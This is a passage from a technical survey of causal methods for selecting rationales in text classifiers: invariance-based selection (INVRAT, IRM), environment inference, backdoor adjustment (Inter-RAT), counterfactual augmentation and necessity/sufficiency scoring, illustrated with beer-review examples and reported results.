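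A program cannot check the condition directly, so Chang and colleagues restate it in terms of entropy:

$$Y \perp E \mid Z \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z)$$

Extra information never increases entropy on average, so the left-hand entropy is at most as large as the right-hand one. Two predictors estimate the two sides. The environment-blind predictor reads only the rationale, while the environment-aware predictor also receives the environment's number. Both minimise their own cross-entropy, and the selector minimises

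$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}} + \lambda\, h(\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aware}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $h$ is an increasing function, for instance one that returns positive gaps unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training alternates between the networks. The selector cooperates with the environment-blind predictor and competes with the environment-aware one, whose improvements widen the gap and so raise the selector's loss.

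If the selector keeps the verdict, the environment-aware predictor can learn a separate probability for each brewery and achieve a lower loss than the predictor that isn't told the brewery. This gap disappears if the selector keeps the smell remark, because knowing the brewery then doesn't help. The gap for the verdict is only about 0.0017 bits here, almost exactly the verdict's advantage in the pooled data, so $\lambda$ has to be at least about 1 for the objective to favor the smell remark. The argument also assumes that both predictors fit the data perfectly. An undertrained environment-aware predictor won't reveal a gap this small, so the selector will still be able to keep the verdict without a penalty.

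### What else passes the test

The causes of the label pass the test, but so do other selections. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) works out exactly which sets of variables satisfy the independence condition. If the environments differ in the right ways, a set passes when it contains every direct cause of the label and none of the label's effects. The direct causes are the smallest such set.

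In the first toy graph, the palate text is neither a cause nor an effect of the label, so the aroma text and the palate text pass together. INVRAT relies on its length limit to leave out the palate text. If the limit is longer than the causal remark, the selector can fill the remaining space with spurious text without penalty.

The two-brewery example also falls short of Patel's conditions. Excluding an effect of the label requires at least one environment that changes how the effect arises, but the breweries differ only in their share of good smells. The smell remark and the verdict together therefore predict the label equally well at both breweries. When the remark and verdict are both good, the label is positive with probability 0.988 at either brewery. The pair is also more informative than the smell remark alone, so optimizing INVRAT's objective would select it if the length limit allowed.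 Chang and colleagues point out that real environments may alter the verdicts and palate remarks too. The pair would no longer predict equally well if one brewery's fans gave glowing verdicts whatever the smell.

A private code between the selector and predictor can also pass the invariance test, because a code that signals the label perfectly does so in every environment. INVRAT's objective has no term to prevent this problem, known as degeneration.

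### A guarantee for the worst case

Chang and colleagues prove that the smell remark is the safest rationale when nobody knows what the test data will look like. The theorem assumes the three-variable graph, one training environment and one test environment. An opponent designs the test environment to make the predictor's loss as large as possible. The opponent controls three distributions: how common good smell remarks are ($\pi_1$), how the verdict depends on the smell remark and the label ($\pi_2$), and how the palate remark depends on the other two parts ($\pi_3$). The link from smell remark to label is out of the opponent's reach. The theorem states that

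$$X_1 = \arg\min_{Z} \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3} \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(Z;\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3)$$

where $Z$ can be any combination of the three parts. It also assumes unlimited training data, a predictor that does not know the environment but can represent any probabilities, and training that reaches the best possible solution.

The opponent can always make the verdict and the palate remark independent of the label. A predictor that learned to use them can then do no better than one that uses only the smell remark. The loss from using only the smell remark does not depend on $\pi_2$ or $\pi_3$, so no other rationale has a lower worst-case loss.

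With the numbers above, a predictor that uses the smell remark has a loss of 0.47 bits in every test environment. A predictor that uses only the verdict has the same loss at the first brewery, but its loss rises to 3.32 bits if test verdicts always contradict the label.

The theorem justifies INVRAT's target, the smell remark, but does not show that the game between the three networks will find it. Its standard is also pessimistic, because if verdicts still predict the label as they did in training, a predictor that reads both the verdict and the smell remark is more accurate than one that reads only the smell remark.

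### Planted punctuation in film reviews

To test whether the game works with real networks, Chang and colleagues planted a shortcut in IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They split the 25,000 training reviews at random into two environments and inserted a comma or a full stop into each review, depending on its label. The mark agreed with the label with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. In the test reviews the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.3, so the mark usually pointed to the wrong label.

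RNP selected the planted punctuation in 78.24 per cent of test reviews and classified 72.25 per cent of all test reviews correctly. INVRAT never selected the punctuation and classified 87.05 per cent correctly. A classifier that used only the punctuation would have been right about 20 per cent of the time, so RNP must also have relied on real words. Chang and colleagues left 3PLAYER out because complement control would force its selector to include the punctuation.

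This is a clear result under favourable conditions. The experimenters knew the only shortcut and made its strength differ between the environments. They also chose the training settings using validation reviews in which the punctuation carried no information, which favours settings that lead a model to ignore the punctuation. RNP's settings were chosen the same way, but it still selected the punctuation.

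### Correlated beer reviews

The beer experiment used correlations already in the data. For each aspect, Chang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the ratings of the other aspects, leaving out the overall rating. A small error means that the ratings agree. The first environment came from the quarter of reviews with the smallest errors, and the second came from the next quarter. Each environment contained 5,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, for a training set of 10,000. The validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors, where the other aspects predict the rating much less well.

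Each rationale was a single unbroken passage of 10, 20 or 30 tokens. The selector scored every position in the review, and the passage started at the position with the highest score. Chang and colleagues chose fixed lengths because the competing methods did much worse with the usual penalties. Rationale F1, in per cent, was:

| Length | Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
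| 10 | RNP | 8.07 | 20.30 | 21.40 |
| 10 | 3PLAYER | 9.50 | 32.57 | 10.65 |
| 10 | INVRAT | 29.43 | 32.36 | 24.86 |
| 20 | RNP | 12.31 | 34.25 | 21.60 |
| 20 | 3PLAYER | 14.47 | 35.81 | 22.63 |
| 20 | INVRAT | 53.48 | 42.62 | 48.00 |
| 30 | RNP | 29.29 | 48.02 | 24.47 |
| 30 | 3PLAYER | 14.03 | 39.67 | 28.18 |
| 30 | INVRAT | 60.70 | 53.75 | 33.87 |

INVRAT came first in eight of the nine comparisons and effectively tied with 3PLAYER in the other, aroma at 10 tokens. Its lead was about 39 points for appearance at 20 tokens but less than 6 for aroma at 30 tokens.

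Accuracy barely reflected these differences. With 20-token rationales for appearance, 3PLAYER classified 82.56 per cent of validation reviews correctly and INVRAT 81.30 per cent. But only 15.63 per cent of the tokens 3PLAYER selected were in the human highlights, compared with 58.03 per cent for INVRAT.

The palate results suggest that training was unstable. When the passage grew from 20 to 30 tokens, INVRAT's recall fell from 52.75 to 46.91 per cent. Extending the same passages could not have lowered recall, so the selector must have selected different parts of many reviews. The results do not include a measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences between methods are hard to interpret.

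Chang and colleagues also asked people to judge the rationales. For each aspect, they set aside 400 reviews from the less correlated half. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw only the selected words and guessed which aspect they described. They guessed most accurately from INVRAT's rationales, for every aspect and at every length. The test suits the problem well because people who see a passage about palate will guess "palate", even if the passage predicts the aroma label. It does not measure whether the passage supports the right label.

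### Environments made from ratings

The method needs someone to divide the data into environments. Liu and colleagues (2023) objected that this takes strong prior knowledge, such as extra labels for the non-causal features, and that the method deals only with spurious features identified in advance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* that data from several environments can be hard to collect, and they design their method for a single environment.

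The beer experiment supports the complaint about extra labels. An aroma classifier normally trains on reviews and aroma ratings, but creating the environments also required ratings for appearance, palate and taste. RNP and 3PLAYER were not given these extra ratings. A simpler way to use them is to train on reviews where the ratings disagree, as Lei and colleagues did to build the decorrelated data.

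The rating-based environments also break the method's assumption that the environment influences the text but has no direct link to the label, because the label's own rating helps determine each review's environment. In the first toy graph, the aroma text matches the label with probability 0.9 and the two texts agree with probability 0.82. Suppose that the palate rating always matches the palate text, and that it agrees with the aroma label in 90 per cent of reviews in one environment and 70 per cent in the other. After praise for the aroma, the label is positive with probability 0.945 in the first environment and 0.883 in the second, so even the causal text does not predict equally well in both. After praise for the palate, the gap is larger, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The penalty therefore still favours the aroma text, but only because it is less unstable than the palate text.

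Chang and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by suggesting beer brand as a natural environment, since some brands do better on appearance and others on palate. Using brand requires no extra ratings or list of spurious features. But their experiment didn't use it, so it doesn't show whether ordinary differences between brands are large enough for the game to work.

### The limits of invariant risk minimization

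Other objections concern IRM itself. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label and others vary by environment. When the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on the varying features. When the function is non-linear, a predictor can nearly satisfy IRM and match the ideal predictor on almost all training data, yet get nearly every answer wrong once the spurious correlations reverse.

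INVRAT used two environments in both experiments. That was enough to handle one planted shortcut, but a beer review contains many kinds of spurious text. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse predictors that can combine features freely, whereas INVRAT's predictor receives only the selected words. This limits what the predictor can exploit, although the selector still receives the whole review.

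Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that IRMv1, the usual practical version of IRM, can miss even simple invariances and generalise worse than ordinary training. They trace the problem to a computational shortcut. IRMv1 multiplies the predictor's output by a dummy factor of 1 and penalises any environment in which a slightly different factor would reduce the loss, instead of training a separate classifier for each environment. INVRAT avoids this weakness because it trains a full environment-aware predictor, but it may well share IRM's high sensitivity to the particular sample of data, which Kamath and colleagues also report.

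Patel's experiments show that invariance is hard to test with limited data. Two natural tests wrongly rejected invariant sets 49.3 and 100 per cent of the time, when the intended rate was 5 per cent.

Adding more environments is not enough if they are alike. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how differently the environments disturb the spurious features. If all the environments disturb these features in the same way, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant part, and a few diverse environments can help more than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where the data contain enough information but, under a standard kind of hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can extract it. These are worst cases in a mathematical model, and nothing suggests that beer reviews resemble them.

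The best recent evidence on text is more encouraging. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared IRM with ordinary training on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts from the label, from a hidden common cause, and by selecting texts in which a feature agreed with the label. The selection method resembles Chang and colleagues' use of ratings. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It was less accurate on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

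Grunenwald and colleagues then varied how much the environments differed. With no difference, IRM did no better than ordinary training, and its advantage tended to grow as the difference increased. This helps to explain the mixed results of the earlier work they review. In one study of sentence pairs, using existing genres of text as environments helped little, while environments built to expose a known bias worked better.

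They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They again constructed the environments, so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99 per cent of the biographies in one and 80 per cent in the other. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy when the correlation was reversed rose from 43.35 to 78.78 per cent.

In a third test, the shortcut had a meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues used film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name usually accompanied praise and Adam Sandler's usually accompanied criticism. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong IRM penalty cut this drop to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9 to 70.4 per cent. A weaker penalty preserved overall accuracy but removed much less of the name's effect. A small average effect can also hide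 opposite effects on positive and negative reviews.

These experiments used only a single linear layer trained on top of a fixed language model, so they don't address Liu and colleagues' objection that IRM overfits and is hard to apply to larger models. The classifiers also had no selector and read the whole text.

### Inferring the environments

If nobody has divided the data, a program might try to infer a division from the texts and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. In their example, $X_1$ matches the label 75 per cent of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85 per cent of the time. Two different histories produce exactly the same pooled data:

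- $X_1$ causes the label, and $X_2$ is a copy of the label that is right 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other.
- $X_2$ causes the label, and $X_1$ is a copy of the label that is right 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in the other.

No method can identify the causal feature from the pooled data alone. Liu and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues as showing that it is nearly impossible to partition a dataset so that IRM removes every non-causal feature, but the theorem is narrower. When Lin and colleagues supply the true environments in their example, IRM identifies the right feature under both histories. Their remedy is to infer environments from additional information attached to each item, such as dates or locations, by searching for the division that maximises a penalty much like INVRAT's gap between predictors.

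Other methods replace the missing information with an assumption about which features a network learns first. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) trains an ordinary classifier and uses its behaviour to divide the data. This improved accuracy for the group classified least accurately in CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. But the method depends on the first classifier having learned the shortcut. On images of coloured digits, it worked when noisy labels made colour a better clue than shape, and failed when shape was the better clue.

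Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, deliberately strengthen the first classifier's bias. They train two networks on different halves of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other half, XRM often changes that example's label to match the mistake, so both networks rely more on the shortcut. Examples that either network misclassifies at the end of training form one environment, and the rest form the other. Unlike earlier methods, XRM needs no human-labelled environments for tuning.

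Pezeshki and colleagues tested the inferred environments with GroupDRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. On CivilComments, accuracy for that group was 66.6 per cent without environments, 72.2 with XRM's environments and 73.8 with human-annotated ones. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 68.6, 72.1 and 73.4. The benefit depended on the training method, however, and with SUBG, XRM's environments reduced the CivilComments figure from 65.4 to 44.6 per cent.

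The assumption behind these methods is doubtful for beer reviews, because praise for the palate is no easier to learn than praise for the aroma. If the first network learns the aroma text, it will misclassify the reviews in which that text is misleading. The inferred environments will then make the aroma text look unstable, and the invariance penalty will push the selector away from the causal words. Lin and colleagues produced this kind of failure with digits whose colour determined the label. Environment inference led to 17.8 per cent accuracy on the test images, compared with 84.7 per cent for IRM with the true environments.

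Two newer methods infer environments for other kinds of data. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) groups graphs with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. *MOTIF* (2026), which predicts the properties of materials, uses a language model to propose nine chemically meaningful ways to group them. MOTIF then discards any grouping that doesn't improve predictions on held-out training data made to resemble unfamiliar materials. Some groupings failed because nearly all the materials fell into one group.

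Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited and agrees that there is no general recipe for choosing environments. He suggests that language models could propose them, though his proposal concerns language models' answers and includes no experiments. For beer reviews, *MOTIF*'s procedure might propose grouping reviews by brewery, beer style and year, then keep only the groupings that help on unfamiliar reviews. Unlike XRM, it would draw on knowledge from outside the texts and labels, as Lin and colleagues' theorem requires.

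## Adjusting for confounders and training on counterfactual text

Invariance methods need environments, and good ones are hard to find. If a common cause such as beer quality creates the spurious correlation, another option is to correct for that cause directly. The standard tool is the backdoor adjustment, which calculates the effect of an intervention from observational data. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a version of it into both the selector and the predictor in *Interventional Rationalization*, and called the method Inter-RAT.

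### A backdoor adjustment with numbers

In the toy beer graph, the palate text is linked to the aroma label only through a backdoor path, which runs back to the beer's quality and then forward to the label. Let $C$ be the confounder, and let $do(Z)$ mean that someone sets the text $Z$ by hand. The ordinary and the adjusted probabilities are

$$P(Y \mid Z) = \sum_c P(Y \mid Z, c)\,P(c \mid Z) \qquad\qquad P(Y \mid do(Z)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid Z, c)\,P(c)$$

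The ordinary and adjusted probabilities differ only in how they weight good and bad beers. The ordinary one uses their shares among reviews that contain $Z$, and the adjusted one uses their shares among all reviews.

The aroma label is positive for 82 per cent of good beers and 18 per cent of bad ones. Among reviews that praise the palate, 90 per cent are of good beers, so the ordinary probability of a positive label is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. Half of all reviews are of good beers, so the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5. The imaginary editor got the same result by inserting praise for the palate into every review. When a review praises the aroma, the label is positive with probability 0.9 whether the beer is good or bad, so the ordinary and adjusted probabilities are both 0.9.

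The calculation requires the quality of each beer, which the dataset doesn't record. Suppose that the data contain a stand-in for quality, say a note of whether the brewery has a good reputation, and that it has no other connection with the text or the label. Adjusting for the stand-in gives these results:

| How often the stand-in matches the beer's quality | Adjusted probability of a positive label after praise for the palate |
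|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.756 |
| 80% | 0.713 |
| 95% | 0.601 |
| 99% | 0.526 |
| 100% | 0.500 |

Adjusting for a stand-in that matches the confounder four times out of five removes only about a sixth of the spurious association, which is the main worry about Inter-RAT. Liu and colleagues objected in 2024 that confounders are extremely hard to measure because datasets don't usually contain them.

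### The confounder in Inter-RAT

Yue and colleagues call their confounder the context prior. In their causal graph, it influences which words appear in the text, which words the selector keeps, and the label. They illustrate it with Chinese criminal cases, where the task is to predict the charge. In one case, the defendant punched a man during a quarrel, and the man fell, hit his head and later died, although the defendant had tried to resuscitate him. The correct charge was manslaughter, but intentional homicide is more common in the data and often appears with words about violence and death. A classifier that has learned this association selects those words and ignores the ones that indicate negligence.

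The arrow from the confounder to the label has to be justified separately, because a perfect rationale would contain everything relevant to the label. Yue and colleagues attribute the arrow to the sparsity target. If a selector has to keep half of "He thinks this beer smells great and tastes terrific", it will keep the remarks about both smell and taste.

To make the confounder computable, they replace it with the set of labels. Each label $i$ gets a vector $c_i$, and the selector processes a token $x_t$ as follows:

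1. An encoder turns the token into a vector $f(x_t)$.
2. The selector compares this vector with every label vector and converts the similarities into weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each label vector by its weight and by $P(c_i)$, the label's share of the training data, and adds up the results.
4. It combines the sum with the token's own vector to calculate the probability of keeping the token.

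In symbols,

$$P(m_t \mid do(X)) \approx \text{softmax}\Big(W_1 f(x_t) + W_2 \sum_i \lambda_i\, c_i\, P(c_i)\Big)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices. The exact adjustment would run the softmax once for each label and average the outputs. Inter-RAT averages the inputs instead, an approximation that needs only one run. The predictor does the same, with a vector for the whole rationale in place of the token's vector.

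### Whether the label can stand in for the confounder

Using the labels is defensible. Yue and colleagues cite earlier work that treats the label set as a partly observed effect of the hidden confounder. In the beer graph, the label is an effect of quality and agrees with it 82 per cent of the time. The method also needs no environments or extra ratings, because every classification dataset has labels.

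But a literal adjustment for the label would be useless. Once the label is known, the text can't change its probability, so $P(Y \mid Z, c)$ is 1 when $c$ equals $Y$ and 0 otherwise. The adjusted probability is then the label's overall frequency. In the toy graph it would be 0.5 after praise for the palate, which is correct, but also 0.5 after praise for the aroma, where the right answer is 0.9. This adjustment also breaks the textbook rule against adjusting for an effect of the variable whose influence is being measured.

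Inter-RAT avoids this result because it uses the full set of label vectors for every review and never looks up the review's own label. It therefore doesn't group reviews by the value of the confounder, as a backdoor adjustment does to remove confounding. It only adds a layer that compares words with labels. When the labels are equally common, $P(c_i)$ is the same for all of them and only rescales $W_2$, so the layer is ordinary attention over label vectors. The training loss still rewards accuracy, and nothing in the formula makes palate text less useful for predicting an aroma label.

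Another problem with the selector's half of the adjustment is that $P(Z \mid do(X))$ equals $P(Z \mid X)$, because a trained selector takes only the text as input and handles it the same way whether it was edited or occurred naturally. The confounder can affect the selector's choices only through the training data.

Yue and colleagues compared the full method with a version that had the adjustment in the selector but not in the predictor. On about 30,000 palate reviews, the two versions classified about equally well when rationales were short. As the sparsity target rose and rationales got longer, the full method kept improving, while the partial one improved slowly and sometimes got worse. This fits the argument about surplus tokens, but the adjustment also adds a layer to the predictor, which might help with longer rationales for other reasons.

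In the other experiment, Yue and colleagues tested whether Inter-RAT merely exploits the label frequencies. Positive labels far outnumber negative ones in the appearance data they used. When they replaced the true frequencies with equal ones, rationale F1 fell even for negative reviews, so the method wasn't simply favouring the majority class. But the test set had hardly any negative reviews, and the result shows only that the true frequencies are useful, not that they remove confounding.

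A comparison in the same paper suggests that the benefit comes from the extra layer. NeurJudge, a classifier built for legal cases, also compares the text with label vectors but ignores the label frequencies. It predicted charges with 89.9 per cent accuracy, against 89.4 for Inter-RAT. Yue and colleagues suggest that NeurJudge is an approximate causal intervention, and attribute its small lead to its use of links between charges, law articles and penalties. It is at least as natural to conclude that label vectors help classifiers whether or not they are derived from a causal graph. Inter-RAT found better rationales than INVRAT on average in the paper's beer experiments, but this doesn't show that removing confounding was the reason.

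### Rewriting the rationale under the opposite label

A program can edit a text and train on the result instead of calculating what the edit would do. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) start with a review such as "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific", labeled positive for smell. They change "great" to "awful", leave the remark about taste alone and change the smell label to negative. The training set then contains both versions.

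In the toy graph, a perfect set of such edits would make the palate text useless for predicting the label. The palate text matches the label in 75.6 per cent of the original reviews and 24.4 per cent of the edited ones, or 50 per cent overall. The aroma text still matches the label 90 per cent of the time, because each edit changes both the aroma text and the label.

The procedure needs no human highlights. It has four steps:

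1. Train an ordinary cooperative selector and predictor.
2. Train two language models, one for each label, to fill in the blanks left by removing the rationale. They learn to write text that the original predictor assigns to the intended label and that another network can't distinguish from real reviews.
3. Produce an opposite-label version of each training review.
4. Train a new selector and predictor on the original and rewritten reviews together, again for accuracy alone.

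One negative review described the smell as "a bit of grain, fairly mild". To make the review positive, the language model replaced this with "caramel malt and toffee dominate the nose", but it left in the complaint that there was little to pick out in the aroma.

Plyler and colleagues included two controls. One rewrote the rationale but kept its label, to test whether extra data alone would help. The other swapped words for their antonyms. The selectors kept 10 per cent of the tokens, and the table gives their precision against the human highlights, in per cent, averaged over six runs for beer and nine for hotels:

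| Dataset | No added text | Same-label rewriting | Antonyms | Opposite-label rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, correlated | 56.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| Beer aroma, correlated | 45.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| Beer palate, correlated | 35.0 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 41.2 |
| Beer appearance, decorrelated | 86.9 | 82.0 | 67.7 | 82.8 |
| Beer aroma, decorrelated | 79.7 | 83.6 | 9.3 | 86.7 |
| Beer palate, decorrelated | 46.4 | 66.0 | 10.8 | 67.8 |
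| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 12.3 | 39.8 |

The correlated beer data provide the best evidence for the causal explanation. Same-label rewriting lowered precision for all three aspects, while opposite-label rewriting raised it, so the gain came from changing the label. But in the decorrelated palate data, the two kinds of rewriting did almost equally well, so most of the improvement there can't be due to weaker spurious correlations.

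Scores without added text also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17.2 points for correlated appearance and 29.2 for decorrelated palate. Plyler and colleagues found that a few runs with nearly useless selectors caused much of this spread, and that excluding those runs could bring the averages closer together. More reliable training may therefore account for part of the gain.

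### When the first selector is wrong

The method relies on a selector that already fails to separate causal from spurious text. If it selects the taste remark in a review labeled for smell, the rewritten version reads "smells great, tastes terrible" but has a negative smell label. This trains the next selector to disregard the smell remark.

Plyler and colleagues worked out how many such errors the method can tolerate. If the selector picks the spurious text in a share $e$ of reviews, then in the combined data

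$$P(Y \mid X_{\text{causal}})_{\text{new}} = e\,P(Y) + (1-e)\,P(Y \mid X_{\text{causal}})$$

$$P(Y \mid X_{\text{spurious}})_{\text{new}} = (1-e)\,P(Y) + e\,P(Y \mid X_{\text{spurious}})$$

The method counts as successful if it increases the causal text's lead in mutual information with the label. In the toy graph, the aroma text starts 0.33 bits ahead of the palate text. The lead grows to 0.41 bits with a 10 per cent error rate but shrinks to 0.22 bits with a 30 per cent rate. The break-even point is about 18 per cent. The method tolerates a higher error rate when the spurious text is more informative about the label. If both texts are equally informative, it helps as long as the error rate is below 50 per cent.

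The real selectors had a precision of between 35 and 56 per cent on the correlated beer data, much worse than the toy graph allows. Plyler and Chi (2025) acknowledge in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that the method should not have worked according to the original analysis.

Their explanation is that some errors do little harm. If the selector wrongly removes the taste remark but the replacement is about smell, the result might be, "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." This is nonsense, but it doesn't teach the next selector that taste determines the smell label. In their revised formula, the effective error rate is the average of how often the selector removes the wrong text and how often the program inserts the wrong text. If the inserted text is always about the right aspect, the break-even point in the toy graph doubles to about 36 per cent.

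Plyler and Chi put this into practice by dropping the language models. Their selector picks one sentence, and the program replaces it with a sentence selected from a review with the opposite label. Replacements come only from the 10% of reviews in each class that the predictor classified correctly with the most confidence. A new selector then trains on the edited reviews and supplies the sentences for the next round. The process stops when another round brings no improvement, which took at most five rounds.

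For beer aroma, precision rose from 56.0 per cent with ordinary training to 77.8 after one round and 93.6 at the end. For hotel location, it rose from 71.0 to 84.7 and then 88.0. Precision barely changed for hotel cleanliness, from 55.8 to 56.0. It rose from 23.1 to 37.6 for beer palate, but with a standard deviation of 21 points over three runs. These figures are for whole sentences, so they are not comparable with the token scores in the table above.

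Repetition can also reinforce a mistake. Plyler and Chi prove, for a simplified two-variable case, that the error rate shrinks from round to round only if it starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, each round strengthens the spurious text until the causal text carries no information about the label. Something similar may have happened with restaurant reviews written by the language model Llama 2, where two of the three runs settled on sentences about food and the other on a different aspect.

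Counterfactual training alone doesn't prevent degeneration, in which the selector encodes the label in the position of the text it selects. In most cases, the selector eventually chose the first sentence for one label and any other sentence for the other. Plyler and Chi therefore discarded versions of the model whose selections came from noticeably different positions in positive and negative reviews.

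The causal assumption is that the selected words determine a review's label. The program therefore assigns the opposite label to the edited review without having a person rate it. Because of this assumption, Plyler and colleagues describe their method as amplifying some signals relative to others, and recommend checking for unwanted biases before and after using it.

### Finding shortcuts with human highlights

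Human highlights can show where a selector goes wrong. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, use highlights for a quarter of the training texts. They first train an ordinary cooperative model without highlights, then run it on the highlighted texts. If the model selects three or more consecutive tokens that people didn't highlight, they count those tokens as a potential shortcut. In one negative film review, for example, the model selected the remark that the film "received a lukewarm response" on review sites.

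Their method, SSR, uses these shortcuts in one of two ways. The simpler version gives the predictor each shortcut alone and trains it to assign every label the same probability. The other version tries to extend this training to texts without highlights. It trains a network to imitate a shortcut's internal representation from the full text, then uses the imitations in place of real shortcuts.

A fair comparison is with a model that has the same highlights but makes no use of shortcuts. The table shows rationale F1, in per cent, on five datasets:

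| Dataset | No highlights | Highlights for 25% of texts | The same highlights plus simpler SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28.1 | 30.4 | 33.2 |
| MultiRC (questions about passages) | 23.9 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 19.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 8.9 | 25.1 | 26.8 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 25.4 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

SSR helped on every dataset, by 0.8 to 5.9 points, but the highlights themselves made a much larger difference than SSR on all datasets except film reviews. The highlights also made the larger difference when Yue and colleagues trained models on film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested them on short reviews by experts. Classification F1 was 45.3 per cent without highlights, 75.9 with them and 79.4 with the simpler version of SSR.

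They also created more training texts by replacing the shortcuts with random words or words of similar meaning. This usually helped, but on MultiRC, using words of similar meaning lowered the simpler version's rationale F1 from 56.2 to 42.7 per cent.

SSR defines shortcuts broadly. A phrase that annotators left unhighlighted might be spurious, but it might also be noise, part of a private code, or a real reason that they missed. For example, a film's poor reception is arguably decent evidence about the film. SSR therefore trains the predictor to agree with annotators, which is also what rationale F1 measures.

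### Counterfactuals written by language models

Better language models should make better edits, and *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a small version of the language model T5. A selector blanks out the rationale, and T5 fills the gaps given the opposite label. A new selector then trains on pairs of original and rewritten texts, with a penalty for choosing different parts of the two.

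When T5 rewrote film reviews with 30 per cent of the text blanked out, a separate classifier assigned the intended label to 75.8 per cent of them. With 50 per cent blanked out, this rose to 93.2 per cent, almost the same as the 93.4 per cent for edits by people. But people changed the text far less, with an average distance between the original and the edited text of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for T5. Such heavy rewriting defeats the purpose of counterfactual training, which is to keep the spurious text fixed while the label changes. The classifier check is also imperfect, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut will assign the intended label to an edit that changes only the shortcut.

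Larger language models don't reliably solve this. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested whether several models could edit a text so that their own answer would change. In one set of tests, 35 to 96 per cent of edits worked on decision-making scenarios and 11 to 100 per cent on another dataset, depending on the model. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better. Plyler and Chi suggest using language models to rewrite rationales made up of scattered tokens, where swapping text between reviews would produce gibberish. In their own experiments, however, they used Llama 2 to write the original reviews, not the counterfactuals.

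In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues edit texts when the classifier is used instead of during training. An auxiliary model rewrites each incoming text to change the value of a known shortcut, and the method takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for the different versions. The best variant performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was balanced. The method resembles a backdoor adjustment and has a similar weakness, since the correct weights depend on the training data and generally cannot be recovered from the trained classifier and unlabelled texts. Matton and colleagues state assumptions under which the classifier's own word probabilities supply the weights, and propose tests to detect when those assumptions fail. Someone must identify the shortcut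 beforehand, and the method produces a corrected prediction but no rationale.

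## Scoring each word for necessity and sufficiency

Counterfactual training needs convincing rewritten reviews, which are hard to produce. Deleting a word is much simpler. Causal rationalization (CR), which Zhang and colleagues designed for a single environment, deletes selected words one at a time during training and records how far the predicted probability of the correct label falls. A large fall counts as evidence that the word causes the label. This reasoning is based on a theory about how likely it is that one event caused another.

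### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a possible cause and an outcome, each of which either occurs or doesn't. Let $x$ mean that the cause is present and $x'$ that it is absent, and let $y$ and $y'$ mean the same for the outcome. $Y_x$ is the outcome that would follow if someone made the cause present. Three probabilities describe the link between them:

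- The probability of necessity, $PN = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid x, y)$, applies to cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred. It is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency, $PS = P(Y_x = y \mid x', y')$, applies to cases where neither occurred. It is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, $PNS = P(Y_x = y,\, Y_{x'} = y')$, applies to all cases. It is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

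Suppose that the cause is praise for a beer's aroma, the alternative is criticism, and the outcome is a positive aroma label. Nobody can observe both versions of the same review, so data alone don't determine these probabilities, but they do set limits. If no common cause affects both the praise and the label, then

$$\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')] \;\le\; PNS \;\le\; \min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')]$$

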